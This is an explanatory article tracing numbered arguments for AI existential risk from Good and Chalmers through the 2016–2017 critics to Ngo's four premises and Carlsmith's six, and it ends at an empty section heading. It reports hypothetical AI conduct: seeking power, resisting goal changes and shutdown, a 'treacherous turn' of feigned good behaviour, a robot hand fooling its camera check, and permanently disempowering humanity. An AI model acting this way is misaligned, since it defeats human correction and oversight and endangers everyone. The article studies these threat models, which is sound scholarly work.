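# Explicit premise-by-premise statements of AI risk written after the 2016–2017 exchanges

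## What the critics of 2016–2017 attacked, and what had been written down by then

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. Extinction is one example. Permanently losing control to machines could be another, even if people survived. Statisticians and science fiction writers had considered the idea for decades before the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to a large audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

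In 2016 and 2017 several well-known technologists replied that the fear of AI rested on bad assumptions. Most of them attacked the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve machines until they leave people far behind. Defenders often answered that the critics had attacked the wrong claim. An outsider could hardly judge who was right, because nobody had yet stated the case for AI risk as a short set of premises that both sides agreed was the argument in dispute. "AGI safety from first principles" (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" (2021), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, were later attempts to supply one.

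### The basic ideas

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to a 1965 article by the British statistician I. J. Good. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. In present-day terms, an intelligence explosion is a period of explosive growth in AI capability caused by AI doing the work of improving AI. For example, an AI system might find a cheaper way to train AI systems, and the next system might find a cheaper way still, with each step taking less time than the one before.

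Recursive self-improvement is a narrower idea, in which one system repeatedly improves itself and uses each gain to make the next. Good's machines build successors, so his intelligence explosion does not strictly require a machine that rewrites itself. Later writers on both sides often treat the two ideas as one.

How fast machines improve and what they aim at were separate questions from the beginning. Good had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. His best-known sentence calls the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Many quotations drop this condition, but the longer version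 that Gizmodo printed keeps it.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any final goal. The stock example is a powerful and perfectly rational machine whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in the world. It appears in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the California institute he co-founded and for many years the main home of the argument. Someone can accept the thesis, which is only about what is possible, without conceding that anybody is likely to build such a machine.

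Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as power and survival, help with most goals, so many kinds of agent will seek them. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine needs matter and energy whether its goal is to fill a galaxy with happy beings or with paperclips. With either goal, it would also do better if nobody switched it off. Such a machine could be dangerous to people without hating them, because it may have a use for the things they depend on.

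An AI system is misaligned if its goals lead it to act in ways its makers did not intend. MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015), by Nate Soares, gives the example of a very capable machine whose goal is a world free of cancer. The most direct way it can find to achieve this might include kidnapping people for experiments and resisting anyone who tried to change its goal, since a change would slow the work.

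### What defenders had on paper

The most careful numbered argument before 2016 was the work of the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for artificial intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" for intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for intelligence as far beyond the best human as the best human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

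1. Unless some defeater intervenes, AI will exist before long.
2. Unless some defeater intervenes, AI+ will follow soon after AI.
3. Unless some defeater intervenes, AI++ will follow soon after AI+.
4. Therefore, unless some defeater intervenes, AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and he intended both to be cautious. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research.

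The intelligence explosion is in the third premise, which Chalmers supported by a kind of induction. Let δ be the amount by which the first AI+ system is more intelligent than its creator. If every system in the chain can create another that exceeds it by at least δ, and enough steps of δ add up to superintelligence, then the chain reaches superintelligence. This argument depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also showed how the thesis could fail. For example, a 10% gain in intelligence might allow only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then keep increasing but never exceed the starting point by more than roughly 21%, so there would be no explosion.

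Stating the argument as premises helped its opponents. Chalmers wrote that doing this with a speculative thesis shows exactly what opponents have to deny, and what they would have to give up by denying it. But his conclusion is that superintelligence will exist. His introduction mentions the end of the human race as one of several possible dangers, alongside possible benefits such as a cure for all known diseases. None of the three premises is about what goals the machines would have, so a reader could accept all of them and still expect superintelligence to turn out very well for humanity.

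Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes a book-length case for expecting catastrophe, but its premises are spread over several chapters, not set out in a numbered list. Chapter 4 is about how quickly AI might go from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. This is only the last part of take-off in the broad sense, which runs from roughly present AI capability to a much higher and riskier level. Chapter 5 is about whether the leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. Chapter 7 covers orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Near the start of chapter 8, Bostrom combines these points, arguing that the first superintelligence might be able to shape the whole future, might have goals nothing like ours, and would probably have reasons to gather resources without end. That passage is the closest the book comes to a short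 statement of the argument, and it depends on several chapters of qualified argument. Much of the rest of the book is about how to control such a machine.

So a critic of Bostrom had to decide which claims his argument depended on. The intelligence explosion was a reasonable guess, because a fast take-off makes it much easier for one system to get far ahead of all the others. But Bostrom also discussed slower take-offs and worlds with many competing AI systems, and he stated in the preface that his argument did not include the claim that a breakthrough was near.

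Short lists existed too, and here the trouble was that they differed. Yudkowsky's list of 2013 has five theses, and the intelligence explosion is the first. A sufficiently smart AI, on this thesis, will find large gains that it can reinvest, for instance by improving its own algorithms or by buying or stealing server time. After orthogonality and instrumental convergence come two theses about human values: that they take a great deal of information to specify, and that a goal system 90% right would not secure 90% of the value. (Nine correct digits of a ten-digit phone number do not reach someone who is 90% the right person.)

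Two years later, at the same institute, Soares gave four claims as the core of the argument: people have a general ability to solve problems across many domains; AI systems could become much more intelligent than people; if they do, their decisions will shape the future; and they will not be beneficial by default. The intelligence explosion is not one of the four. He mentions software self-improvement under the third claim, as one of several ways a machine might gain an advantage over humanity, along with manipulating people and copying itself. He thought the third claim was the most uncertain. Under each claim he also gave an opposing view and a short reply, which answered some of the 2017 objections in advance. He linked to Yudkowsky's list as related reading but did not explain why he had left out its first thesis.

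Defenders had therefore stated some of their case, but they lacked a short, agreed list of premises for catastrophe.

### Four critics and their targets

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave the talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People" in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. The text, *Superintelligence* (2016), is on his website Idle Words. It criticizes Bostrom's scenario of a machine that reaches human level and then surpasses it in a very short time, but much of the talk is about what believing in this scenario does to people. Boing Boing (2016) recommended the talk that December, and did so again almost ten years later in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026).

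Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, followed on 25 April 2017 with *The AI Cargo Cult*. He attacked the expectation that superhuman AI is coming soon, and his leading objection was that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising. In November 2017 François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, argued that an intelligence explosion is implausible.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, separated four predictions (Brooks, 2017). A is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning machines that operate in the world much as living beings do. B is the Singularity, in which AI becomes better than people at AI research and then advances rapidly on its own. C is machines of superhuman competence that do not share human values. D is machines that actively dislike people and decide to destroy them. Brooks thought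 A was possible in principle but very far off. He was scathing about B, pointing out that no program at the time could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, though that is no longer true.

Brooks's case against C, misaligned values, owes little to his case against B, the intelligence explosion. He denied that anyone could end up with a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people had set, yet unable to understand the trouble it was causing those people. He added that nobody would be taken by surprise, since less capable and merely annoying machines would come first and people would adjust. He also argued that a paperclip machine could not commandeer the world's factories, because rewiring them takes consultants and tradespeople weeks. Brooks listed seven errors of prediction in the essay and marked each with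 the letters of the ideas it damages most. He marked naive faith in exponential growth with A once and B several times, but never with C. So anyone who gave up the intelligence explosion would still have had to answer most of his objections to misaligned values.

### The lists the critics wrote

Two of the four critics numbered the argument's premises themselves, which defenders had not agreed on how to do. Cegłowski listed six premises that he said Bostrom's argument needs. Kelly listed five assumptions, which also appear in the copy of his essay on his website, The Technium, titled *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*.

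| Item | Claim | Does it assume self-improvement or unlimited growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Cegłowski 1 | Thinking minds exist | No |
| Cegłowski 2 | The brain is ordinary matter, so electronics could in principle reproduce what it does | No |
| Cegłowski 3 | Many kinds of mind are possible, some far more intelligent than ours | No; he expects a natural limit somewhere |
| Cegłowski 4 | Computers can still become much smaller and faster | No; large growth, up to a physical limit |
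| Cegłowski 5 | An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics | Self-improvement, in part: it must be able to redesign itself without slow relearning |
| Cegłowski 6 | Whatever its goals, an AI will want to improve itself, again and again | Self-improvement |
| Kelly 1 | AI is already getting smarter than us, at an exponential rate | Exponential growth, already under way |
| Kelly 2 | We will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like our own | No |
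| Kelly 3 | We can make human intelligence in silicon | No |
| Kelly 4 | Intelligence can expand without limit | Unlimited growth |
| Kelly 5 | Once there is an "exploding superintelligence", it can solve most of our problems | An intelligence explosion |

Five of the eleven items depend on self-improvement or runaway growth. In Cegłowski's list they come last, and the conclusion requires them because premises 1 to 4 establish only that very intelligent machines are possible.

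Neither list includes a premise that the machine's goals will be bad. Cegłowski went straight from his six premises to disaster, though he knew that the argument needs something about goals. Just after the list, he explained that, on the view he was describing, an AI's values would not resemble ours unless somebody tuned them with care. Later he attacked the orthogonality thesis, arguing that complex minds probably have complex motives. His six premises also leave out the claim that superior intelligence brings power over other creatures, which he spent a good deal of effort challenging with his arguments about Stephen Hawking's cat, Einstein's cat and the emus that outlasted the Australian army in the 1930s.

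Kelly's list fits the case for catastrophe less well. He introduced it as the set of assumptions behind superhuman intelligence "arising soon", which is a claim about timing that Bostrom had expressly declined to make. The fifth assumption is a hope. If a superintelligence turned out unable to cure cancer quickly, its admirers would be disappointed, but it would not follow that the machine was safe. (Kelly's reason does bear on the explosion as well: experiments on living cells take calendar time however clever the experimenter, and he thought that inventing better minds would need experiments too.)

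*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, shows that it is easy to accept one of the claims without accepting the others. It doubts that the Singularity is imminent but considers it almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours. Kelly allowed that superhuman AI was a remote existential threat worth considering, and he agreed that engineers should try to build friendly AI. He disputed how probable the threat was and objected to letting such a small probability steer science and policy.

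The critics were nonetheless attacking a real position. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that their institute, then called the Singularity Institute, aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. A reader who started with that paper, or with the first of the five theses, would reasonably have concluded that refuting the explosion meant refuting the argument.

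Defenders often replied that their case did not depend on the claim under attack. In January 2017 Matthew Gray answered Cegłowski in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). Gray thought that Cegłowski had laid out Bostrom's full argument well, but corrected him on premise 6. Bostrom held only that self-improvement is a useful subgoal for many goals, if it is feasible, and not that every general intelligence will want it. Cegłowski had also objected that people who cannot build a secure webcam will hardly solve ethics in code at the first attempt. Gray agreed, and said that a sensible research plan would avoid any need to. Cegłowski's objection that existing AI did not look capable of improving itself drew the reply that starting work now does not depend on smarter-than-human machines being imminent. When Chollet's essay came out at the end of that year, Yudkowsky wrote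 in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that recursive self-improvement was "only one input" to the question of how AI gains capability.

Each of these replies may well be correct. But a critic who hears "that is not my argument" is entitled to ask which argument is, and in 2017 the answer depended on whom one asked. Gray, to his credit, tried to give one. He named five propositions and wrote that he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he stopped believing any of them:

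1. An agent can grow in power without growing in benevolence.
2. Other things equal, more computational ability leads to more power.
3. Computational ability can feed self-improvement, in a loop that doubles at intervals nearer to weeks than to years.
4. Developers have strong economic incentives to build autonomous agents that roughly maximise whatever objective people assign them.
5. A general problem solver without empathy would be easier to build than one with it.

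Gray added that the list was not exhaustive, and that he and Cegłowski would need a longer exchange to arrive at one that both thought crucial. The third proposition is a fast intelligence explosion, which Soares had left off his list eighteen months earlier. A critic who refuted it would have refuted one of Gray's five propositions but none of Soares's four claims, and had no way of telling which list needed to be refuted.

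## How supporters found, between 2018 and 2020, that they held several different arguments

People inside the field soon began to ask the same thing. In 2018 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, gave a talk in London called *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* His audience was effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Open Philanthropy, the leading grant-maker in this area, was giving only about 5% of its grants to AI risk, but the movement's career advisers were promoting work on AI, and quite a few people had changed jobs or were considering it. Garfinkel (2018) asked whether the published arguments were good enough to justify such decisions.

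*Superintelligence* had drawn Garfinkel into the field, and he still thought it was one of the better things to work on, but he wanted to know what the argument was. The loosest version is that the long-term future matters most, that technology will change it greatly, and that AI may change it more than any other technology, so people should work on AI. Garfinkel found the premises plausible but thought the conclusion did not follow. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted the industrial revolution to turn out well could probably have done very little about it. Anyone worried about AI therefore needs a more specific account of what might go wrong. Garfinkel discussed wars between great powers, bad decisions that become permanent, and catastrophic accidents with advanced systems, the subject of Bostrom's central argument.

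Garfinkel thought most writing on such accidents described much the same scenario. A single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than any person or other machine. Researchers then give it a goal that turns out to be too simple, and it pursues this goal on its own and nobody can stop it. He saw no clear reason to expect one system to leap ahead like this. He also pointed out that in machine learning, where programs learn from data or feedback, developers usually choose the feedback before the system becomes capable, rather than giving a goal to a system that is already capable. Such systems already learned things that nobody could specify exactly, such as how to recognize a face, so it was unclear why human preferences should be so much harder to learn.

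Garfinkel also warned about what he called "justification drift". If a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change, its members may be rationalizing. When an audience member asked whether this had happened, he offered himself as an example, since he had begun with accidents and now gave more weight to war and instability. By then, about a year after Chollet's essay against the intelligence explosion, he had also met technical researchers who used to worry especially about such an explosion. They still worried about accidents, but their arguments no longer depended on a single massive jump.

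### Ngo's six arguments

Richard Ngo met the same variety at a 2019 conference on beneficial AI. He had assumed that AI safety researchers were describing different sides of one idea. Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, separated six arguments, any of which a person could believe without believing the others:

1. **Maximisers are dangerous.** A superintelligent AI will pursue some objective as hard as it can, nobody can write down the right objective, and the AI will improve too fast for anyone to correct it.
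2. **Target loading.** Even people who knew exactly what they wanted from an AI would not know how to build one that tries to do it.
3. **Prosaic alignment.** AI built without any great breakthrough comes to run the economy, and competition punishes whoever slows down to make it share human values.
4. **Human safety.** Nobody is fit to hold absolute power for very long, so an AI that faithfully carries out even a kind person's values could end badly.
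5. **Misuse and vulnerabilities.** Obedient AI could still help people to invent terrible weapons, entrench a dictatorship or make enormous mistakes.
6. **Large impacts.** AI will change the world so much that steering it is worth the effort; in a stronger version, people become the second most intelligent species and lose control of their future.

Ngo called the first argument the main thesis of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. It is the only one of the six that has a very rapid rise in machine intelligence as a step, so a critic who disproved the intelligence explosion would have seriously weakened that argument but done much less damage to the other five. The critics of 2017 could fairly reply that they had criticized the original argument, since Ngo wrote that most of the others came from it or built on it.

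Ngo was uneasy about having found so many arguments. More arguments normally make a conclusion more likely, but weak ones are easy to make up, and a single strong argument can outweigh them all. Like Garfinkel, he thought that a field which keeps its conclusions while changing its reasons should worry about motivated thinking. He counted the number of arguments as weak evidence against their quality. But he also noted, crediting Beth Barnes for the comparison, that someone worried about nuclear weapons in the 1930s might have feared deliberate use, accidental use, an unexpectedly large chain reaction or political instability. Those fears were different, but the general worry was still reasonable. Ngo concluded that the AI safety community remained confused about the problem it faced, and that its members needed to explain their ideas in writing that anyone could read.

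Some readers were less troubled. David Moss replied that it is suspicious when people believe something for one reason, see that reason fail and then find another, but that holding several reasons at once is ordinary. Another commenter suggested that a good outcome might need several things to go right, with each researcher worrying about whichever looked hardest. This is a sensible way to read much of the list. The second and fourth arguments, for example, do not compete if people need both to learn how to give an AI a goal and to choose a good one, as they may. But this reading does not cover the example Ngo gave in reply to Moss, that newer safety researchers seemed to think intelligence explosions less likely. Those researchers had come to doubt part of the original argument, not just chosen a different part of the problem to worry about.

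Less than three weeks later, in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) added an argument that was not on the list. Dai argued that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and that people may build powerful AI before they or their machines can answer those questions.

### What the sudden jump was for

Tom Adamczewski, who had also been working at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote an essay on these changes in February 2019. He was starting a new job, so he published it that May without revising it. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) identifies three features of Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence*: the danger comes from the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend; AI capability rises in a sudden jump, or "discontinuity"; and an existential catastrophe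 is likely.

Adamczewski thought that Bostrom's argument depended on the jump in several places. A system that suddenly pulls far ahead of its rivals might gain a decisive strategic advantage. The jump also leaves no time to solve the alignment problem by trial and error. And it makes a "treacherous turn" more plausible, Bostrom's term for an AI behaving well while it is weak and turning on people once they can no longer stop it. With gradual progress, people would presumably have seen weaker systems attempt such deception and fail.

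Later writers dropped some of these features. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the jump but kept the alignment problem. In their version, AI systems that do not share human values spread through the economy, and human values gradually lose most of their influence on what happens. A comment under Adamczewski's summary of the essay explains that one AI system must be far ahead of the next best system to overpower everybody, while AI systems as a whole only have to be far ahead of people to take control of the future from them. Other writers dropped the alignment problem too, and worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values.

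The newer arguments led to weaker conclusions. Adamczewski read Christiano and Grace as taking no position on whether the loss they described would count as existential, and he thought the risks unrelated to alignment rarely would. Most of these arguments had also been written up only briefly. He wanted people to say which argument motivated them, since the answer affects which safety research is worth doing and how much effort AI deserves compared with other causes. Being explicit could also prevent damaging misunderstandings with sceptics, like the many that arose in the exchanges of 2016 and 2017.

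One reader fairly objected that many people who prepared for a sudden jump had never thought it probable, only likely enough to justify preparing. They could accept every argument for gradual progress, lower their estimate of its likelihood somewhat, and carry on with the same work.

### Garfinkel on gradual progress

Many of Adamczewski's ideas came from Garfinkel, who set out his own version in an interview of more than two and a half hours. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris published it as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* on 9 July 2020, about a year after it was recorded.

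Garfinkel's main objection was to what he called the "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase he took from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI consists for years of narrow programs that do not change the world very much, and then, within a day or perhaps a month, somebody has a single system with roughly the abilities of a person. Garfinkel separated this jump from a second one, in which the human-level system quickly becomes far more intelligent than anybody. Defenders had written very little about the first jump but at length about the second, which is the one that critics of the intelligence explosion attacked. Garfinkel could not remember anything in *Superintelligence* that argued directly for the first.

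The second jump partly depends on the first. Howie Lempel, the interviewer, asked whether a feedback loop might start once one AI system contributed more to AI research than all the others combined. Garfinkel answered that no system could reach that position unless some jump had already put it far ahead. He thought it more natural to expect AI to take over a few more tasks each year while individual systems slowly became more general. The first machine able to do everything a person can would then arrive in a world already full of machines better than people at most things.

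If progress is gradual, people have more warning and more time to build institutions, though Garfinkel admitted that warning can achieve little, as climate change shows. They would also meet safety problems in mild forms first. He gave the example of a simulated robot hand that learned to appear to grasp an object by placing itself between the object and the camera. Developers could test remedies on systems like this one and use other AI systems to help check more advanced ones.

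Lempel objected that a really intelligent system would know better than to give any warning. Garfinkel replied that with enormous numbers of AI systems in use, some would try to deceive people before they were good at it. Children lie all the time, he said, and often get caught. His reply is a good answer to the claim that nobody would notice the problem, but a weaker one to the claim that nobody would fix it. The commenter who compared the two kinds of lead also thought that early misalignment might be obvious but still hard to correct, in systems that behaved well enough for people to keep using them. Another commenter imagined decades of worsening accidents, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up, until one accident was too big to recover from.

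Garfinkel put the chance of a jump like the one in the classic arguments below 10%, and called the number somewhat made up. He gave at least a one in three chance that economic and technological change would eventually become radically faster, but less than 5% that the transition would be abrupt, taking only two years or so.

Garfinkel had two further objections. The first was that a system's goals and abilities usually take shape together during training. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a question thread he opened after the interview came out, he wrote that developers of a cleaning robot that cared only about dust would see their mistake before the robot could work a door knob. The second was to reasoning from the fact that most possible goals would lead an AI to seek power. He noted that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but engineers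 do not build aeroplanes that way. He accepted the orthogonality thesis and rejected the popular objection, similar to one of Brooks's, that such a clever machine would know better.

### Too little scrutiny

Garfinkel complained that the arguments had received too little scrutiny. The detailed ones no longer persuaded him much, and the ones he found more plausible existed mainly as blog posts, so he was not comfortable telling people to give millions of dollars or change their careers. He described an exchange that began when Christiano published an account of how AI might go wrong. The economist Robin Hanson read it as a claim about agents, such as doctors or mechanics, whose interests differ from their clients'. Hanson objected that nothing in the economics of that problem implies that a cleverer agent is a worse one. Christiano answered, and the discussion more or less stopped after a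 few short posts.

The objections lowered Garfinkel's estimate of the chance of an existential accident by roughly a factor of ten. In the question thread he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at between 0.1% and 1%. But he compared his position to finding a gap in a published proof, which does not show that the theorem is false. He also thought that society spent far too little on AI safety, less than it had cost to make and market the film *The Boss Baby*.

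*Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a sympathetic reply to the 2018 talk, agrees that the field had no good critics, because sceptics in machine learning found the arguments too obviously wrong to spend time on. Wei Dai disagreed in the question thread, writing that he and others had noticed many of the problems and discussed them on the forum LessWrong. Garfinkel accepted this and said that Hanson and Grace had written good critiques years before. The complaint then becomes that criticism existed but had little effect, which is perhaps worse. In the interview, Garfinkel suggested that readers who noticed a missing step often assumed that someone more expert had filled it in, perhaps in a private document, while others saw that the arguments were widely accepted and assumed that somebody had checked them carefully.

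### Had the argument really changed?

In an exchange with Dai below the list of six arguments, Ngo offered three possible explanations for the shift. The first was that new people had joined the field, disagreed with the original arguments and brought their own. The second was that some of the original proponents had changed their minds. The third was that readers had misunderstood the original arguments, or that the proponents had stressed some of their beliefs at the expense of others, so that only the emphasis had changed. Ngo doubted that any one of these explained most of the shift, and he considered the first two weak evidence against the importance of AI safety.

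Dai leaned towards the third. He recalled that several of the supposedly new arguments had been around since the early days, though few people had written them up clearly. Another commenter made a similar point about Adamczewski's essay, saying that people who feared misuse of AI already existed in 2010, but the AI safety community did not yet count them as members.

Participants in the 2020 question thread also disagreed about how views had changed. Garfinkel was fairly confident that average views had moved over the previous three years, and that new evidence could not be the whole reason, since people could have published many of the arguments for gradual progress a decade earlier. A commenter who knew many of the same researchers said that nearly everyone he could think of who had a considered view in 2017 still held it, but that younger people had since arrived who agreed more with Christiano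 than with MIRI. Yet he also remembered hearing in the summer of 2017, including from staff at key organisations, that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky model. If he was right, Chollet's essay that November attacked an idea that some insiders already considered out of date, though hardly anyone had said so publicly.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, answered Adamczewski, Garfinkel and Ngo in a footnote. He saw some drift in the arguments, but for him and various people he knew, the "basic thrust" had stayed much the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad they might have reasons to take power from people. He did not regard a sudden or concentrated take-off as essential to this argument. In the footnote he reports what he and his acquaintances believed, without comparing earlier texts with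 later ones.

Dated texts would be better evidence. If newcomers brought the change, the older authors should have kept writing much the same things while new authors made the new arguments. If authors changed their minds, some should rely on a sudden jump in one text and drop it in a later one. Garfinkel's change of mind is on record, but he came to the argument as a reader of Bostrom and was not one of its founders. Early texts that make the case without any jump would be evidence of misreading, or for Carlsmith's view that the thrust stayed constant.

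Such texts exist, but others point the opposite way. Soares's four claims of 2015 come close to Carlsmith's basic thrust, while Yudkowsky's list of 2013 begins with the intelligence explosion. Carlsmith is probably right that the broad worry had not changed much. But Adamczewski was writing about the reasons for thinking catastrophe likely, and a worry that broad can stay the same while people replace the reasons behind it.

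Ngo also changed his mind, and came to see the first three of his six arguments and the stronger version of the sixth as parts of a single argument. He named it the "second species argument" and set it out at length in 2020.

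## How the 2020 and 2021 statements are built

In September 2020, Ngo published *AGI safety from first principles*, a report of about 15,000 words in six parts. Ngo (2020) wrote that the existing arguments had left him dissatisfied because the early work was less relevant to modern machine learning and the more recent work was scattered and brief. He had meant only to summarise other people's arguments, but the text grew into a statement of his own views that tried to take no earlier claim for granted. One reader, who had often been unsure what to link to, praised it for putting the case online in a fairly condensed form.

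### Ngo's four premises

Stated informally, the second species argument starts from the premise that people have control over the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. The next premise is that AI systems will eventually be better than people at the tasks that give people this control. If those systems do not want to obey, humanity could become the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future.

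Ngo thought that this version relied on vague concepts, so he split it into four premises and gave each its own part of the report. He claimed that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that all four come true. The conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles* restates them with his main reasons:

1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, meaning much better at using general cognitive skills to understand the world.
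2. These systems will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals. Many training environments reinforce goal-directed behaviour, and some of the goals will become larger in scope when the systems generalise from their training.
3. By default the goals will be misaligned with what people want, because human desires are complex and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
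4. Such systems would gain control of humanity's future through superior intelligence, technology and coordination. This depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them in use, and how well people cooperate politically and economically.

Soares's four claims of 2015 cover similar ground, but none of them is a separate claim that the machines will pursue large goals of their own. Ngo was less confident of this premise than of any other. He was most confident that people will build machines much more intelligent than themselves, then that misaligned agents of this kind would gain control, then that their goals would be misaligned. He judged each premise on the supposition that the earlier ones were true. Writing P(2 | 1) for the probability of premise 2 if premise 1 is true, his ranking is:

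P(1) ≥ P(4 | 1, 2, 3) ≥ P(3 | 1, 2) ≥ P(2 | 1)

He put no numbers on any of these, and thought there was room for reasonable disagreement about all four.

He thought he might have relied too much on anthropomorphism in premise 2, treating machines as if they were people, but he did not see how to avoid it altogether. The main reason to expect AGI to be a major event is that intelligence mattered so much in human history. But people also needed a relentless drive to survive and thrive, so anyone who predicts what AGI will do with its intelligence has to consider what would motivate it.

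Some of the terms remained loosely defined. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), the podcast host Daniel Filan asked Ngo what he meant by AGI. Ngo said he meant AI that performs comparably to people on a wide range of tasks because it has the general intelligence that people have, and that nobody yet understands precisely what this intelligence is. He compared this to the industrial revolution, when people harnessed far more energy than before without a precise concept of energy. He also thought it was a good first approximation to treat intelligence as something a system can have more or less of.

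Ngo wrote with machine learning in mind, and said that many of his arguments would lose their relevance if the field moved away from it. He treated the training objective as a tool developers use to shape an AI's motivations, not as a description of the goal they want it to have. This partly answers Garfinkel's 2018 complaint that in the usual story, researchers give a goal to a machine that is already capable.

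Recursive improvement is still in the report, but it has a smaller role than in Yudkowsky's list. Ngo named it, along with copying and cultural learning, as one of the ways interactions between many AGIs would matter on the way from human-level AI to superintelligence. It is therefore relevant to premise 1 and to the speed of development mentioned in premise 4, but it is not a premise itself.

Ngo also separated how likely the argument is to be right from how seriously to take it. He borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within a century. People should prepare even if they doubt that the message is genuine or that the aliens are hostile. Ngo warned against applying this reasoning to probabilities far below 1%. If the risk were that small, he thought, the arguments would probably contain some basic confusion,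 which people should clear up before trying to make AI safer.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy in April 2021 and considered Ngo's the most similar existing analysis. He began from the same general worry, but did not rest his argument on comparisons between species, such as the common claim that chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans because humans are more intelligent. He found this claim suggestive but far from airtight, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control many aspects of how they build AI.

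He therefore concentrated on machines that seek power. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to defeat the people cleaning it. An AI system that sought power in ways its designers did not intend would be trying to stop them from correcting the problem. Carlsmith thought that this made an unrecoverable failure much easier to imagine, and he built the premises around it. They say that by 2070:

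1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems, his term for AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed will be much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and will collectively cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
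5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise is conditional on all the earlier ones. Someone judging premise 5, for instance, has to assume that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and then estimate how likely people are to lose control for good.

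Premises 4, 5 and 6 would be enough by themselves. If deployed APS systems seek power on a vast scale, and this leads to a permanent disempowerment that is an existential catastrophe, the conclusion follows whatever the incentives were. Premises 2 and 3 are reasons for expecting premise 4. Carlsmith gave examples of how things could go wrong without them, such as somebody building an APS system out of scientific curiosity or deploying an unattractive one by accident. So he treated his estimate as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. But he said he would feel a lot less worried if any premise turned out to be false.

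Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether he was right. The main arguments do not depend on the date, and a later date would raise his estimate. Kelly and Brooks, who both thought AI of the relevant kind was a long way off, would have disputed premise 1 first. Carlsmith thought it would be strangely confident to give that premise a probability below about 10%.

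The trillion-dollar threshold in premise 4 (in 2021 money) separates a very large disaster from a permanent loss of control. By the figures Carlsmith cites, it is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, somewhat more than the cost of the Chernobyl accident, and a sixteenth of one estimate of Covid-19's cost to the United States. The threshold applies to the total, so many smaller failures could reach it together. Premise 5 also applies "in aggregate", so it could come true without any one system overpowering everybody else.

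### What counts as an APS system

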